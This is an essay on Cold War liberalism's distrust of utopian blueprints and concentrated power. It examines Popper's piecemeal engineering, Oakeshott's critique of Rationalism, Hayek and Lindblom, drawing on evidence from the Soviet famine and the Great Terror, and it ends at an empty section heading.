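# Cold War liberalism's distrust of utopias and concentrated power, and its critics

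## Liberalism before the Cold War and the terror of the 1930s and 1940s

Cold War liberalism is the liberal thought of roughly 1945 to 1970 that put preventing tyranny ahead of perfecting society. Critics gave it the name, and scholars disagree about whom it covers. Müller, in *Fear and freedom* (2008), takes Isaiah Berlin, Raymond Aron and, to a lesser extent, Karl Popper as its exemplars. The Yale historian Samuel Moyn, who has made the fullest case against Cold War liberalism, named Judith Shklar, Berlin, Popper, Hannah Arendt, the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb and the critic Lionel Trilling when he spoke to McAteer in *A Conversation with Samuel Moyn*. Neither list includes Michael Oakeshott, though he made one of the period's best-known arguments against rational planning.

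These writers shared anti-utopianism, the view that pursuing a plan for an ideal society tends to produce coercion and harm even when the aims are good. A utopia, or blueprint, here means a picture of an ideal society used as a plan for remaking the whole of an existing one. Neither a daydream about a better world nor a law against child labour is a utopia in this sense. The regimes they had in mind were totalitarian, meaning that they sought to control all of social life through a single party, an ideology and terror.

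Concentrated power is power over many people, held by one actor or a few, whom others cannot effectively check or remove. Whether others can check or remove them matters more than how much power they have. A modern tax office has a great deal of power over millions of people, but courts can overrule it and voters can replace the ministers who run it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) traces to Cicero and Machiavelli a view of freedom based on the same idea, that a person who lives at another's mercy is unfree even if the master never interferes.

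Emancipation means freeing people from domination, poverty and inherited status so that they can shape their own lives. Before 1914, most liberals thought history was moving toward it.

### What liberals hoped for

Classical liberals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to restrict liberty. They also defended private property, partly because it disperses power. F. A. Hayek later gave the standard example, that a press cannot be free if the government controls the printing works. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most nineteenth-century liberal economists accepted safety rules, banking regulation and public harbours and roads, and many encouraged trade unions.

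John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) added an ideal of self-development to liberalism. He argued that people should try out different ways of living because nobody yet knows which are best and because a person grows by choosing. He defended a wider suffrage, including votes for women, for a similar reason, that people learn to govern by taking part in government. He also feared the tyranny of majorities and wanted proportional representation to protect minorities.

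This liberalism had a large exception. Mill, who had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote in *Individual Freedom* (an extract from *On Liberty*, 1859) that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians," provided that the ruler aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He was justifying unchecked power over whole peoples for the sake of their progress, which is very close to what liberals a century later would condemn in communists.

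By the 1880s, slums, disease and the end of the long mid-Victorian boom had discredited the older liberal belief that growth alone would cure poverty, as *The New Liberalism* (2023) recounts. The Oxford philosopher T. H. Green responded with a fuller idea of freedom, in which a person is free only when self-directed. Other "new liberals" stressed effective power, arguing that a person too poor to use an opportunity does not really have it.

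L. T. Hobhouse (1864–1929), a journalist and sociologist, combined Green's idea with Mill's. Weiler quotes the Italian historian Guido de Ruggiero's verdict that Hobhouse gave the new English liberalism its best formulation. In 1911 Hobhouse gave the example of a trade in which most employers would gladly shorten hours, but a single rival refuses and undercuts them. He argued that this employer is already coercing the rest, so a law binding everybody counters one coercion with another and takes no freedom away on balance. He used such reasoning to defend the old-age pensions, labour exchanges and state insurance that Britain's Liberal governments introduced between 1908 and 1911.

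Some liberals feared the active state that the new liberals favoured. Herbert Spencer warned in 1884 that social legislation was leading to a "coming slavery". The new liberal D. G. Ritchie replied in 1896 that arguments against government action had force when a ruling class governed, but lost it as the people came to govern themselves. His reply depends on democratic checks, so it doesn't address what happens to an active state when those checks disappear.

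Hobhouse had already seen part of the danger of utopias and concentrated power. In the same 1911 book in which he defends pensions, he rejects the construction of utopias as a method of social science. He also rejects a kind of socialism in which superior persons organise the average man's life for his own good without telling him. Distrust of blueprints is therefore older than the Cold War, and Hobhouse saw no conflict between it and a growing welfare state. Moyn's contention that Cold War liberals broke with this past is disputed, but the evidence about the danger had certainly changed by 1945.

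### Famine, terror and genocide

Stalin's government began forcing peasants onto collective farms in late 1929 so that it could use their grain to feed the cities and pay for industry. Central planners had already published targets for how much each region should grow and how much the state would take. Harvests fell in 1931 and 1932, but the state kept collecting grain. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) estimates that about seven million people died in the Soviet Union in 1932–33; published estimates range from 5 to 10.8 million. *Regional 1932–1933 Famine Losses* (Levchuk, Wolowyna and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the population year by year from censuses and registers, and finds 3.94 million excess deaths in Ukraine and 3.32 million in Russia for 1932–34. The figure for Russia excludes Kazakhstan, where another 1 to 1.5 million people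 died. The Kyiv Post reported Levchuk's total for the whole Soviet Union as 8.7 million.

Ukraine grew enough grain in 1932 to feed its people. Soviet officials inflated the harvest figures, so Markevich and colleagues corrected them with planning records that the state had kept secret. They estimated that Ukraine harvested 9.1 million tons, of which the state took 4.2 million. That left rural people with about half a kilogram of grain each per day, when they needed 0.78 kilograms. If all the grain had stayed in Ukraine, everyone there, including townspeople, would have had 0.79 kilograms a day. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus so that peasants could not leave.

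Historians still disagree about whether the famine was an unintended result of bad weather and reckless policy or a deliberate terror against Ukrainians. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine, but new data support the second view, at least in part. Where two provinces had equal harvests, the state took more grain from the one with more ethnic Ukrainians, and more people died there. The size of the harvest did not predict deaths. Markevich and colleagues calculate that famine deaths across Ukraine, Russia and Belarus would have been 77% lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else. Levchuk and colleagues also doubt that grain procurement alone explains the pattern, because the worst losses in Ukraine were in the Kyiv and Kharkiv regions, not in the main grain-growing steppe.

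This dispute matters for anti-utopianism. If the plan for collective agriculture killed these people, the famine is a clear example of an ideal pursued at any cost. If most of them died because the regime wanted to break a nation it feared, the motive was older and less utopian. The Chinese famine of 1959–61 is a clearer example of an ideal pursued at any cost. It killed more people, and it hit the leadership's own rural supporters, with little ethnic pattern.

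The Great Terror followed in 1937. On July 30 the NKVD, the secret police, issued Order No. 00447, which set quotas of 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences. The regions soon exceeded them, according to the Hoover Institution. Zhemkova's *The scale of Soviet political terror* uses the police's own reports to give totals of 936,750 arrests in 1937 and 638,509 in 1938. The records show 682,000 people shot. Ellman's *Soviet Repression Statistics* (2002) estimates all repression deaths in the two years at 950,000 to 1.2 million. The estimate is a range because the records omit some killings, and because camp commanders released dying prisoners, whose deaths then did not count as camp deaths. A more recent tally, in The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, gives 690,000 death sentences, so the estimate of the number shot has changed little in twenty years.

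More than 90% of the Terror's victims died in secret local operations against "kulaks" (supposedly rich peasants) and national minorities such as Poles and Germans, according to the review *Nicolas Werth, L'ivrogne et la marchande de fleurs* (2008). The historian Nicolas Werth has overturned the older picture of a purge of party leaders, which outsiders long held because the Moscow show trials were the part they could see. He describes the Terror as social engineering and "purification", planned at the highest level. On this reading, the Terror fits the anti-utopian case better than the famine does, because officials killed people for belonging to categories that had no place in the new society.

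Writers in the 1940s and 1950s had none of these figures. Until the archives opened, they had to rely on memoirs and survivors' testimony. Robert Conquest later used such sources to estimate that repression killed 2 to 3 million people in 1937–38, more than double the number the records support. Ellman still credits Conquest with describing the horrors accurately.

Hitler's government opened the Dachau concentration camp in March 1933, within two months of taking office, and filled the early camps mainly with communists, social democrats and other opponents. During the war Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, some two thirds of Europe's Jews. Roughly two million died in mass shootings and 2.7 million in killing centres. About 1.1 million people died at Auschwitz, around a million of them Jews. German forces also caused the deaths of some three million Soviet prisoners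 of war and killed hundreds of thousands of disabled people and Roma.

The claim that benevolent plans can end in mass murder rests mostly on the Soviet record, and later on the Chinese, because communism promised emancipation to everybody. The Nazi case supports a narrower conclusion. The racial order the Nazis wanted required removing other peoples, so the killing can be explained without a theory of good intentions gone wrong.

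### Five writers

Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science from a Viennese family of Jewish descent, left for a post in New Zealand in 1937. By his own account, he decided to write *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in March 1938, on the day he heard that Germany had invaded Austria.

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a German Jewish philosopher, fled to Paris in 1933 after the police in Berlin arrested her, and the French interned her in 1940. She reached New York the next year and remained stateless until 1951.

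Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), a historian of ideas at Oxford, came from a Jewish family in Riga and as a small boy saw the 1917 revolution in Petrograd. His parents took him to England in 1921. The Nazis and their collaborators later murdered relatives who had stayed in Latvia.

Judith Shklar (1928–1992) also came from a Jewish family in Riga, which escaped in 1939 and reached Canada by way of Sweden, Siberia and Japan. She spent her career as a political theorist at Harvard.

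Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990), an English philosopher who taught at Cambridge and then at the London School of Economics, served in the British army during the war and never had to flee his country. He argued mainly against the faith in planning that he saw in Britain.

The writers called Cold War liberals did not form a school. Arendt refused the name liberal, most readers class Oakeshott as a conservative, and Berlin had a low opinion of Arendt's work. They also had different targets. Müller observes that Popper and Berlin wrote chiefly against Marxist philosophies of history and less against bureaucratic planning, which was Hayek's main target.

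### From perfect ends to terror

Each of the five argued differently, and none of them would have signed a joint statement. But the case against utopia that people usually draw from them has a simple form:

1. Perfect ends need total means.
2. Total means need unchecked power.
3. Unchecked power ends in terror.

The claim that perfect ends need total means is mostly conceptual. A blueprint covers a whole society, so a planner who leaves some part of life alone has not carried it out. But the claim also rests on the empirical assumption that people will not agree. Monks and kibbutz members have built small ideal communities without force because those who disliked the ideal could stay away or leave, whereas a plan for a whole country includes millions of people who never asked for it.

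The link from total means to unchecked power is also partly logical. If voters can dismiss the planners halfway through, or a court can stop them, the planners cannot guarantee that they will finish. But a programme can be very large without being total, and Ritchie's earlier reply applies to such programmes. Whether elected governments can run huge programmes and remain removable is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between programmes.

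The claim that unchecked power ends in terror is wholly empirical, and it is false as a universal law. Zhemkova's arrest figures fall from 638,509 in 1938 to 44,731 in 1939 and to 1,495 in 1954, the year after Stalin's death. For 1959 to 1987 she gives a total of 12,000. Yet the Communist Party did not intend to let voters remove it from power in either 1937 or 1960. Something besides unchecked power must have produced the Terror, whether Stalin himself, the fear of war or the hunt for class enemies.

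A weaker version of the claim still holds. If nobody can check the rulers, nobody can stop a terror once they begin one. In August 1932, according to Markevich and colleagues, Stalin noted in a letter that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the grain quotas. These local officials of the ruling party were right about the quotas, but Stalin sent two of his closest deputies to get the grain, and in December the Politburo ordered regional authorities to crush resistance to the collections.

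The argument proves less if its steps are weaker. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of the three steps from blueprint to terror holds four times in five when the one before it does. The whole chain then holds about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). That would be an excellent reason never to try a blueprint, but we could conclude much less from it about a large programme that voters can still stop, because such a programme breaks the chain before power becomes unchecked.

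## Popper's case against rebuilding society from a blueprint, 1944–1957

Popper came to politics from the philosophy of science, and his main objection to blueprints was that people who follow them cannot find out when they are wrong. He published *The Poverty of Historicism* in the journal *Economica* in 1944 and 1945, and as a book in 1957. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* appeared in 1945. He made much of the same case more briefly and bluntly in *Utopia and Violence*, a lecture he gave in Brussels in June 1947.

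Popper thought of the two books as his war effort, and he had mainly Hitler in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he at first thought totalitarianism was exclusively right-wing and saw the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal reform. He later opposed Soviet communism without reservation, and he dedicated the 1957 book to victims of the "fascist and communist belief in Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny".

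Popper contrasted two ways of reforming a society. Utopian engineering begins with a blueprint and treats every policy as a step toward it. In piecemeal engineering, the reformer changes one institution to reduce a specific evil, such as unemployment, and is ready to change it again if the results disappoint. A piecemeal reformer may hope that mankind will one day reach perfection, but doesn't base policy on that hope. Popper had four arguments for the piecemeal method. He didn't separate them, but they rest on different premises, and some are much better than others.

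### The growth of knowledge

Historicism was Popper's word for the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. Marx's forecast that capitalism must give way to communism is an example. Popper thought a short argument could refute all such forecasts:

1. The growth of human knowledge affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict today what people will first discover tomorrow, because anyone who could would already know it.
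3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The premises are hard to deny. A forecaster in 1850 who wanted to describe the twentieth century would have needed to know about antibiotics and nuclear fission. But the argument doesn't rule out every forecast. We can say roughly how many forty-year-olds will be alive in twenty years, because new knowledge is unlikely to change the number much. Popper accepted that regularities such as supply and demand hold within a given system, and that history shows trends, though a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system, unlike any society, is isolated and repeats itself.

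The argument takes away an excuse for cruelty, because a ruler who believes that communism is inevitable can treat the suffering on the way as birth pangs. It does not apply to a planner who makes no claims about destiny and simply wants to build a better society, so the case against blueprints has to rest on Popper's other arguments. Popper recognized this limit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found the alliance between historicism and utopian engineering "somewhat strange", since a consistent historicist would think social planning pointless.

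### Learning from one change at a time

Popper held that we know very little about how societies work and that we learn only from our mistakes. He thought we can learn from a mistake only if we can tell which of our actions caused it. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, as quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*, he wrote that the piecemeal engineer would avoid reforms so complex that nobody could "disentangle causes and effects".

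Suppose a government is considering ten reforms, each of which it can adopt or reject. If it adopts all ten on the same day, it sees the result of only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Say, with made-up numbers, that nine of the reforms each raise some agreed measure of welfare by 1 point and the tenth lowers it by 15. The country ends up 6 points worse off, and nobody can tell from the result whether one reform is bad or all of them are. The government can either repeal the whole package and lose nine good reforms or continue with the bad one in place. Had it introduced the reforms one at a time, it would have seen the measure rise by 1 point after each good reform and fall by 15 after the bad one. It could then have repealed the bad one and finished 9 points ahead.

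Staging has drawbacks too. The government tries only 11 of the 1,024 combinations, including the one it started from, so it learns the right lesson only if each reform's effect doesn't depend much on the others. And if each reform takes three years to show results, all ten take thirty years. Afisi (2020), in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, recounts that the philosopher Gürol Irzik made this objection in 1985 with his native Turkey in mind. Afisi adds that other parts of a society keep changing while the reformer changes one. He proposes "many-pieces-at-once" reform, in which governments make several changes together and use control groups and statistics to separate their effects.

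This amends the argument without rejecting it, and the same example shows why it can work. Ten effects plus a starting level make eleven unknowns. If the effects simply add up, a government could in principle separate them within three years by trying a different, well-chosen mixture of the reforms in each of eleven similar provinces. In practice it would need more provinces, because of chance differences between them. How much a government can learn therefore depends on how many distinct comparisons it can make, and a uniform national plan that starts everywhere on one day allows almost none.

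Popper also argued that a reform is piecemeal if it changes few institutions at once, even if it affects forty million people. A utopian might object that social experiments have to be big, because we would learn nothing about socialism in a country from trying it in a single village. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper conceded the point about the village, but he answered that a new tax or penal code is an experiment on the whole country, under normal conditions, and leaves most other institutions as they were. His own examples include health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, educational reform and budgets designed to fight depressions.

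Popper argued that when engineers plan a whole factory in advance, they can do so only because of earlier trial and error with the parts, and that few manufacturers would put a new engine into production from a drawing alone. He also argued that reformers cannot clear away the old society and start fresh, because they, their plans and their standards of decency all belong to it. His historical example was Lenin, who tried to sweep away the old economy under "war communism" and then, after the economic breakdown, brought back money, markets and private property.

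In *Karl Popper on rewrites*, the software blogger leontrolski (2022) reposted a 1940 lecture in which Popper already made most of these points. The post presents the lecture as a warning to programmers who want to replace working systems with perfect ones. The parallel is apt, though a government that abolishes private farming can't keep the old system running until the new one works, as a programmer can.

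### Why planners silence their critics

Popper argued that rebuilding a society takes many years and hurts many people, who will complain. A planner who acted on every complaint would never finish, so the planner has to ignore or suppress the unreasonable ones, and will suppress reasonable ones with them. Even a kind planner can then no longer find out whether the plan is doing any good.

In the 1947 lecture Popper added that science cannot determine ends. It can show how to build an aeroplane or an atomic bomb, but not that we ought to build one, or which of two pictures of the ideal society we should choose. Utopians with different pictures are therefore somewhat like rival religions, and each must win the others over or crush them. Ideas also change during a long period of construction, and if the next generation wants something else, the sacrifices so far may have led in the wrong direction.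 Popper thought planners could prevent this only by using propaganda and force to hold everyone to the original aim. People also fail to behave as the plan assumes, which tempts the planners to remake them to fit the new society.

Popper overstates his case by writing as if all this had to happen. A government can tolerate its critics and outvote them, and it can revise a plan without admitting it. His argument still holds as a claim about incentives. The greater the sacrifices people have already made for a plan, the harder it is for its leaders to say that it has failed, and the more officials and interests depend on its continuing.

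The Soviet famine both supports and complicates the argument. Stalin heard the Ukrainian party committees' complaints about the grain quotas and overrode them, whereas Popper had supposed that a dictator "will not easily hear of complaints". So the free flow of information isn't enough, because somebody also has to be able to make the ruler stop. Popper addressed this need in his theory of democracy. He thought political philosophers had wasted their time asking who should rule, and should instead ask how to design institutions that limit the damage bad rulers can do. He valued elections mainly because they let people get rid of a government without bloodshed.

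### Agreement about evils, and the priority of suffering

Popper also argues that people can agree on present evils more easily than on an ideal. We know poverty and disease from experience or from what those who suffer from them tell us, but we know ideal societies only from dreams and poets. Reformers who target present evils can therefore rely on persuasion and compromise, and have less need of force.

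The comparison seems right, but the agreement is more limited than Popper suggests. Nearly everyone in the 1930s thought unemployment was an evil, yet governments fought bitterly over whether to cure it with public works or lower wages. People have also disagreed about what counts as an evil. Many slaveholders insisted that slavery was good for the slaves. Popper's useful test for such cases was to ask whether those who are not suffering would willingly change places with those who are, and a slaveholder who was honest with himself would have admitted immediately that he would not.

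Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, raises the deeper objection that the distinction between piecemeal and utopian engineering is hard to maintain, because Popper separates facts from decisions so strictly that he cannot explain how a choice of ends could be rational. Choosing which evil to fight first is also a choice of ends. Popper did say that argument can help people decide about aims even though it can't prove an aim correct. That is probably enough for his purpose, since he only needs to claim that arguing about hunger is more productive than arguing about the ideal state.

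Popper concluded that governments should fight misery and leave happiness to private effort. In the lecture he proposed guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, building hospitals and medical schools, and fighting illiteracy as one fights crime. Philosophers call the underlying view, that reducing suffering has priority over increasing happiness, negative utilitarianism. Popper's main reason was that a suffering person's direct appeal for help creates a duty, whereas nobody has a similar duty to make a contented man happier. He also denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain, and said that no generation should be a mere means to the happiness of later ones.

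Minimising suffering faces an objection as a complete theory of ethics, which R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958: a ruler who cared only about that goal should painlessly kill everybody. The objection does not apply to what Popper recommended, because he was proposing a priority for public policy, alongside freedom and equal rights. His refusal ever to balance one person's misery against another's happiness is harder to defend. Every large railway project will predictably injure some of its builders, so a strict ban on such trade-offs would stop nearly all construction. But the rule is very useful as a defence against promises of distant bliss, because under it no amount of future happiness can justify suffering now.

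### Popper and Hayek on the state

Popper's case against blueprints was compatible with a welfare state. He wrote that nobody could question the injustice and inhumanity of the unrestrained capitalism Marx had described, and he wanted state-backed institutions to protect the economically weak from the economically strong, a policy he called "economic interventionism". He also thought all power was dangerous, political power at least as much as economic, so the state that restrains employers needs restraint too. Cornelissen quotes him as calling "the control of the controller" the most fundamental problem of politics.

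Friedrich Hayek, whom Popper admired and drew on, emphasized a different problem in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He argued that central planners need a complete ranking of everybody's needs, from shoes to hospitals, to direct all production, and that no free people agrees on such a ranking. Parliament cannot settle it by majority vote, he argued, so it hands the job to experts, and power ends up with whoever is most willing to impose a ranking. He also thought that prices combine scattered knowledge about needs and costs that no planning office could collect.

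Hayek was less opposed to the state than many of his later admirers. He accepted limits on working hours, state help with insurance against sickness and accidents, and a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing. He and Popper agreed on a basic minimum for the poor but differed over which power to fear most. Hayek saw private property, spread among many owners, as the chief protection against the state, while Popper thought that private owners could also become dangerous and that only a democratic state could restrain them.

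Hayek's argument is strong against a government that tries to run the whole economy but much weaker against one that runs a pension scheme, which needs no complete ranking of needs. The interventions Popper supported could add up over decades to a very powerful state, even if each was sensible when voters approved it. Popper came to worry about this himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in later editions of *The Open Society* he preferred changes to the legal framework where possible, because he thought direct intervention always strengthens the state. The independent scholar Brian Gladish goes further and uses Popper's own theory of knowledge to argue for free markets. But leaving a market alone is also a policy made in ignorance, and somebody should check its results too.

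Social democrats and market liberals nevertheless drifted apart. Saudino (2022), in *Karl Popper and Social Democracy*, recalls that Popper condemned the break as a "fatal split".

### Lindblom on muddling through

In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) argued that sensible officials already worked roughly as Popper said governments should, for reasons that had little to do with tyranny. He imagined an administrator responsible for inflation policy. Under the textbook method, the administrator would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits, the safety of small savings and the avoidance of a stock market crash, and then score every possible policy against the ranking. Nobody has the time or the knowledge to do this, and people don't agree on the ranking.

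Lindblom called the textbook approach the root method and recommended a branch method instead. Officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose among them, and return to the problem later. They often discover how much they care about savings or jobs only when a particular policy would trade one for the other, so they don't settle their values beforehand. Popper's method therefore has an advantage he hadn't stressed, which is that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is good.

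The branch method looks reckless because officials who consider only a few options will overlook many consequences. Lindblom's answer, as *Assessing incrementalism* explains it, was that every important interest has a watchdog. If the finance ministry forgets about farmers, a farmers' lobby will complain, so adjustment among many partisans can cover more values than any central analysis would. This is the weakest part of his case, because in 1959 most Black citizens in the American South could not vote, and nobody guarding their interests had anything like the farm lobby's influence. Small adjustments among the groups already taking part will tend to neglect people who are excluded.

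Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has aged better. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, concludes that it has stood the test of time well.

### What makes a change dangerous

Popper objected to utopian engineering because it was large, fast, hard to reverse and closed to criticism. Collectivisation had all four features, so it is hard to tell from that case which of them did the harm.

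Popper supported national insurance, so he can't have objected to policies merely because they affect many people. Speed does harm when a policy moves faster than reports about its effects, but fast change isn't always dangerous. On 3 September 1967, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight, without disaster. Irreversibility is a separate danger, because even a free press can't help someone the state has already executed. Gradual change can be irreversible too. In the 1920s, companies began adding lead to petrol. This looked like a small technical improvement, so a rule requiring only small steps would have allowed it, but children breathed the lead for decades.

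Immunity from criticism seems the worst of the four, because it lets the other three risks become disasters. Rulers who must listen to criticism can slow down a policy that is moving too fast and break up one that is too big to understand. So the better test of a reform is whether the people it harms can report the harm, and whether someone can force the government to stop before the damage becomes permanent. The New Deal and its successors are the obvious cases for applying this test.

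Small steps can also miss improvements that require several changes at once. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that reform A alone makes a country 3 points worse off, reform B alone makes it 2 points worse off, and the two together make it 10 points better off. A government that tries A, sees the loss and repeals it, and then does the same with B, will never find the improvement. Similarly, when Sweden switched to driving on the right, moving only half the cars would have been much worse than moving none.

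Most of the answer is in Popper's engineering example. He allowed wholesale change where piecemeal experience had already provided the necessary knowledge. Sweden's switch to driving on the right met that condition, because its neighbours had been doing so for years. A government may therefore treat A and B as a single reform when it has good evidence that they belong together. But ten reforms form 45 possible pairs, and a reformer without such evidence has to guess which ones belong together.

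### The charge of conservatism

Herbert Marcuse, a German-born Marxist philosopher in the United States, thought that Popper's rule protected the existing order. In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, a review of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Marcuse (1959) argued that industrial society could now achieve most of what people used to call utopian, so the word had become a way of defaming political opponents. He also thought that the evils Popper wanted to fight one by one might come from the structure of society, in which case the alternative to barbarism "may well involve a change in the structure". On this view, a reformer could relieve unemployment year after year without removing its cause.

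Popper could accept a good deal of this. He never objected to ideals for being unrealised. He pointed out that people had once dismissed the suppression of crime within a state as impossible, and he thought an international police force quite feasible. Nor did he set a fixed limit on how much piecemeal reform might change. According to Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on the 1944 text, he included constitutional reform and thought a series of piecemeal changes might alter the class structure. He insisted that piecemeal reform differed from utopian planning in its caution and readiness for surprises. He also distinguished himself from conservatives such as Oakeshott, who in his view accepted tradition uncritically.

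The reply is partly convincing, because Marcuse doesn't explain how we would know that a new structure was better before everyone was living in it, and that was Popper's question. But the reply depends on making the piecemeal rule much more permissive than it first appears. If a series of reforms may end by changing the class structure, the rule no longer limits how far we go, and only requires us to keep checking the results and keep the power to turn back.

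### Plato, Hegel and Marx

Much of *The Open Society* is an attack on three philosophers, which specialists have long criticized. Popper presented Plato as the founder of totalitarian politics. His best evidence is a passage in the *Republic* where the philosopher-rulers clean the "canvas" of their city by sending everyone over the age of ten into the country, so that the rulers can bring up the children themselves. Popper granted that Plato sincerely wanted to make people happy, which for him made the example more instructive. Classicists replied that he used slanted translations and missed Plato's irony, and they did find errors. His treatment of Hegel drew a more serious charge. Kaufmann (1959) showed that Popper relied largely on a student anthology that contained no complete works, and repeated a mistranslation in which the state is "the march of God through the world".

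Popper acknowledged that Marx rejected plans for ideal societies, but objected to his belief that only a complete transformation of society would do. But in *The Poverty of Historicism* he linked historicism closely with blueprints and central planning. Marcuse replied that Marx left only a brief outline of the first institutions socialism would need and never called socialism an ideal society. The British Marxist Cornforth (1968) went further in *The Open Philosophy And The Open Society*, defending Marxism as a scientific outlook that tests its policies. A Marxist who really tested policies, and who let voters end the experiment, would have little reason to object to Popper's method.

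Popper's arguments against blueprints would hold even if he had misread all three philosophers. Whatever Plato meant by the canvas, a government that makes ten reforms at once can observe only their combined result, and leaders who have asked for great sacrifices dislike admitting mistakes. His account of where totalitarianism came from would be weaker if his readings were wrong, because much of its evidence is the line of ideas he traced from Plato through Hegel to the twentieth century.

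## Oakeshott on technical and practical knowledge, 1947–1962

Popper wanted reformers to state their theories clearly so that others could test them. Michael Oakeshott doubted that anyone could state the most important part of what a good politician knows. In *Rationalism in Politics*, Oakeshott (1947) described the Rationalist, a type of person who trusts no authority except reason and treats politics as a series of problems, each with a correct solution. He thought that nearly all politics, on the right and the left, had become Rationalist, and that this rested on a mistaken theory of knowledge.

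### What a cookery book leaves out

Oakeshott argued that every skilled activity involves two kinds of knowledge. Technical knowledge is what people can write down as rules, such as the Highway Code for drivers. Practical knowledge exists only in use. A pupil acquires it by working alongside someone who has it, and often neither of them can say exactly what the pupil has learned.

Cookery was one of Oakeshott's standard examples. A bread recipe might call for kneading the dough until it is smooth. A baker knows by touch when to stop, but a beginner doesn't. The recipe writer could add that smooth dough springs back when pressed, but then the beginner would need to know how hard to press and how fast the dough should spring back. Any further instruction would raise similar questions. After a week of working beside a baker, the beginner would know when to stop. Oakeshott thought the same was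 true of pianists, doctors, scientists and politicians.

In "Political Education", his 1951 inaugural lecture at the London School of Economics, Oakeshott said that cooking comes before the cookery book, which is written by someone who can already cook and contains only part of what he knows. He thought political ideologies are likewise "abridgments" of how particular people have managed their affairs. In his view, John Locke's theory of government summarised habits that Englishmen already had, but American and French readers took it for a set of principles to put into practice.

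Oakeshott's Rationalist counts only technical knowledge as knowledge. Oakeshott thought its appeal was certainty, because a technique seems to start from nothing and to be fully contained in a book that anyone can learn from. He traced this hope for certainty to Francis Bacon, who wanted a method of discovery that would work "as if by machinery" and put all minds nearly on the same level.

A Rationalist in power therefore abolishes practices whose value he can't see, and has only rules to put in their place. In *The Roots of Conservatism*, a long critique of Oakeshott, Pitkin (1973) explains that the Rationalist doesn't learn from failure because, having discarded the old practice, he can only try another programme. The political scientist James Scott later used a similar idea to explain why state planners fail when they ignore local knowledge.

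If nobody can act on rules alone, the Rationalist may seem unable to do what Oakeshott accuses him of. Pitkin suggests, on Oakeshott's behalf, that believing in Rationalism changes how people act, even though it is always false as a description of how they act. A cook who trusted only the cookbook would still use some skill, but might dismiss the one assistant who knew the oven.

The cookery example also exposes a difficulty, because cooks once judged an oven's heat by hand and now set a thermostat. Oakeshott defined technical knowledge as anything people could formulate precisely, even if nobody has done so yet, so a skill that somebody later turns into rules must have been technical all along. This makes it true by definition that nobody can write practical knowledge down, but it leaves open how much of politics depends on such knowledge. Working out a pension contribution seems closer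 to technical knowledge, while knowing when a coalition partner is about to walk out seems closer to practical knowledge.

### A plan to resist planning

Oakeshott's Rationalism covers much more than utopias. He thought that the Rationalist may have no blueprint for the whole of society but is always "a perfectionist in detail", who wants the one best solution to each problem applied everywhere. His list of Rationalist projects includes H. G. Wells's World State, the 1942 Beveridge Report on social insurance, the 1944 Education Act, votes for women and the revival of Gaelic. It also includes the search for "an innocuous power which may safely be made so great" that it can control all other powers. Popper favoured social insurance and called his own method engineering, and Oakeshott regarded the comparison of politics to engineering as the central myth of Rationalism.

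Oakeshott made the same charge against Hayek, even though Hayek opposed planning. He thought Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* mattered chiefly because it offered a doctrine. He wrote that a "plan to resist all planning" might be better than its opposite, but "belongs to the same style of politics". The National Interest's *A Skeptical Conservative* concludes that Margaret Thatcher's systematic campaign to convert her party to free markets was exactly what Oakeshott had condemned.

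This criticism applies to anti-utopianism whenever it becomes a rule. A politician who opposes every large programme because large programmes lead to tyranny is also following a recipe. In 1948 he would have had to treat Britain's new National Health Service and Stalin's collective farms as the same kind of thing. Conservatives could make this mistake too, and *Conservatism in Britain* (1957) reports that Oakeshott directed some of his finest irony at those who tried to build an ideology of tradition.

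Oakeshott also came to think that distrust needs a counterweight. In a manuscript from about 1952, published after his death, he described European politics as a healthy balance between a "politics of faith" in what government can achieve and a "politics of scepticism". *The Fate of Rationalism in Oakeshott's Thought* (2019) by Man Without Qualities, which summarises an essay by Oakeshott's colleague Kenneth Minogue, presents the manuscript as an attempt to go beyond his simple condemnation of rationalism in 1947.

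Oakeshott's objection applies less to rules that forbid something than to designs for building something, because prohibitions require much less practical knowledge. A baker needs years of practice to make excellent bread but none to obey a rule against putting chalk in the flour. Prohibitions are also often useful because they leave officials no room for judgement. A ban on torture would achieve little if interrogators could set it aside whenever their experience suggested it.

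In his 1956 essay "On Being Conservative", quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), Oakeshott calls governing "a specific and limited activity". The ruler's job is to maintain rules that keep people's interests from colliding and to provide redress for those harmed when others break them. Pitkin quotes him as attributing English freedom to "the absence from our society of overwhelming concentrations of power", rather than to any single device such as habeas corpus or an independent judiciary. He may be right that no one device is enough, but it is hard to see how power would stay dispersed without any of them.

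### The exchange with Popper in 1948

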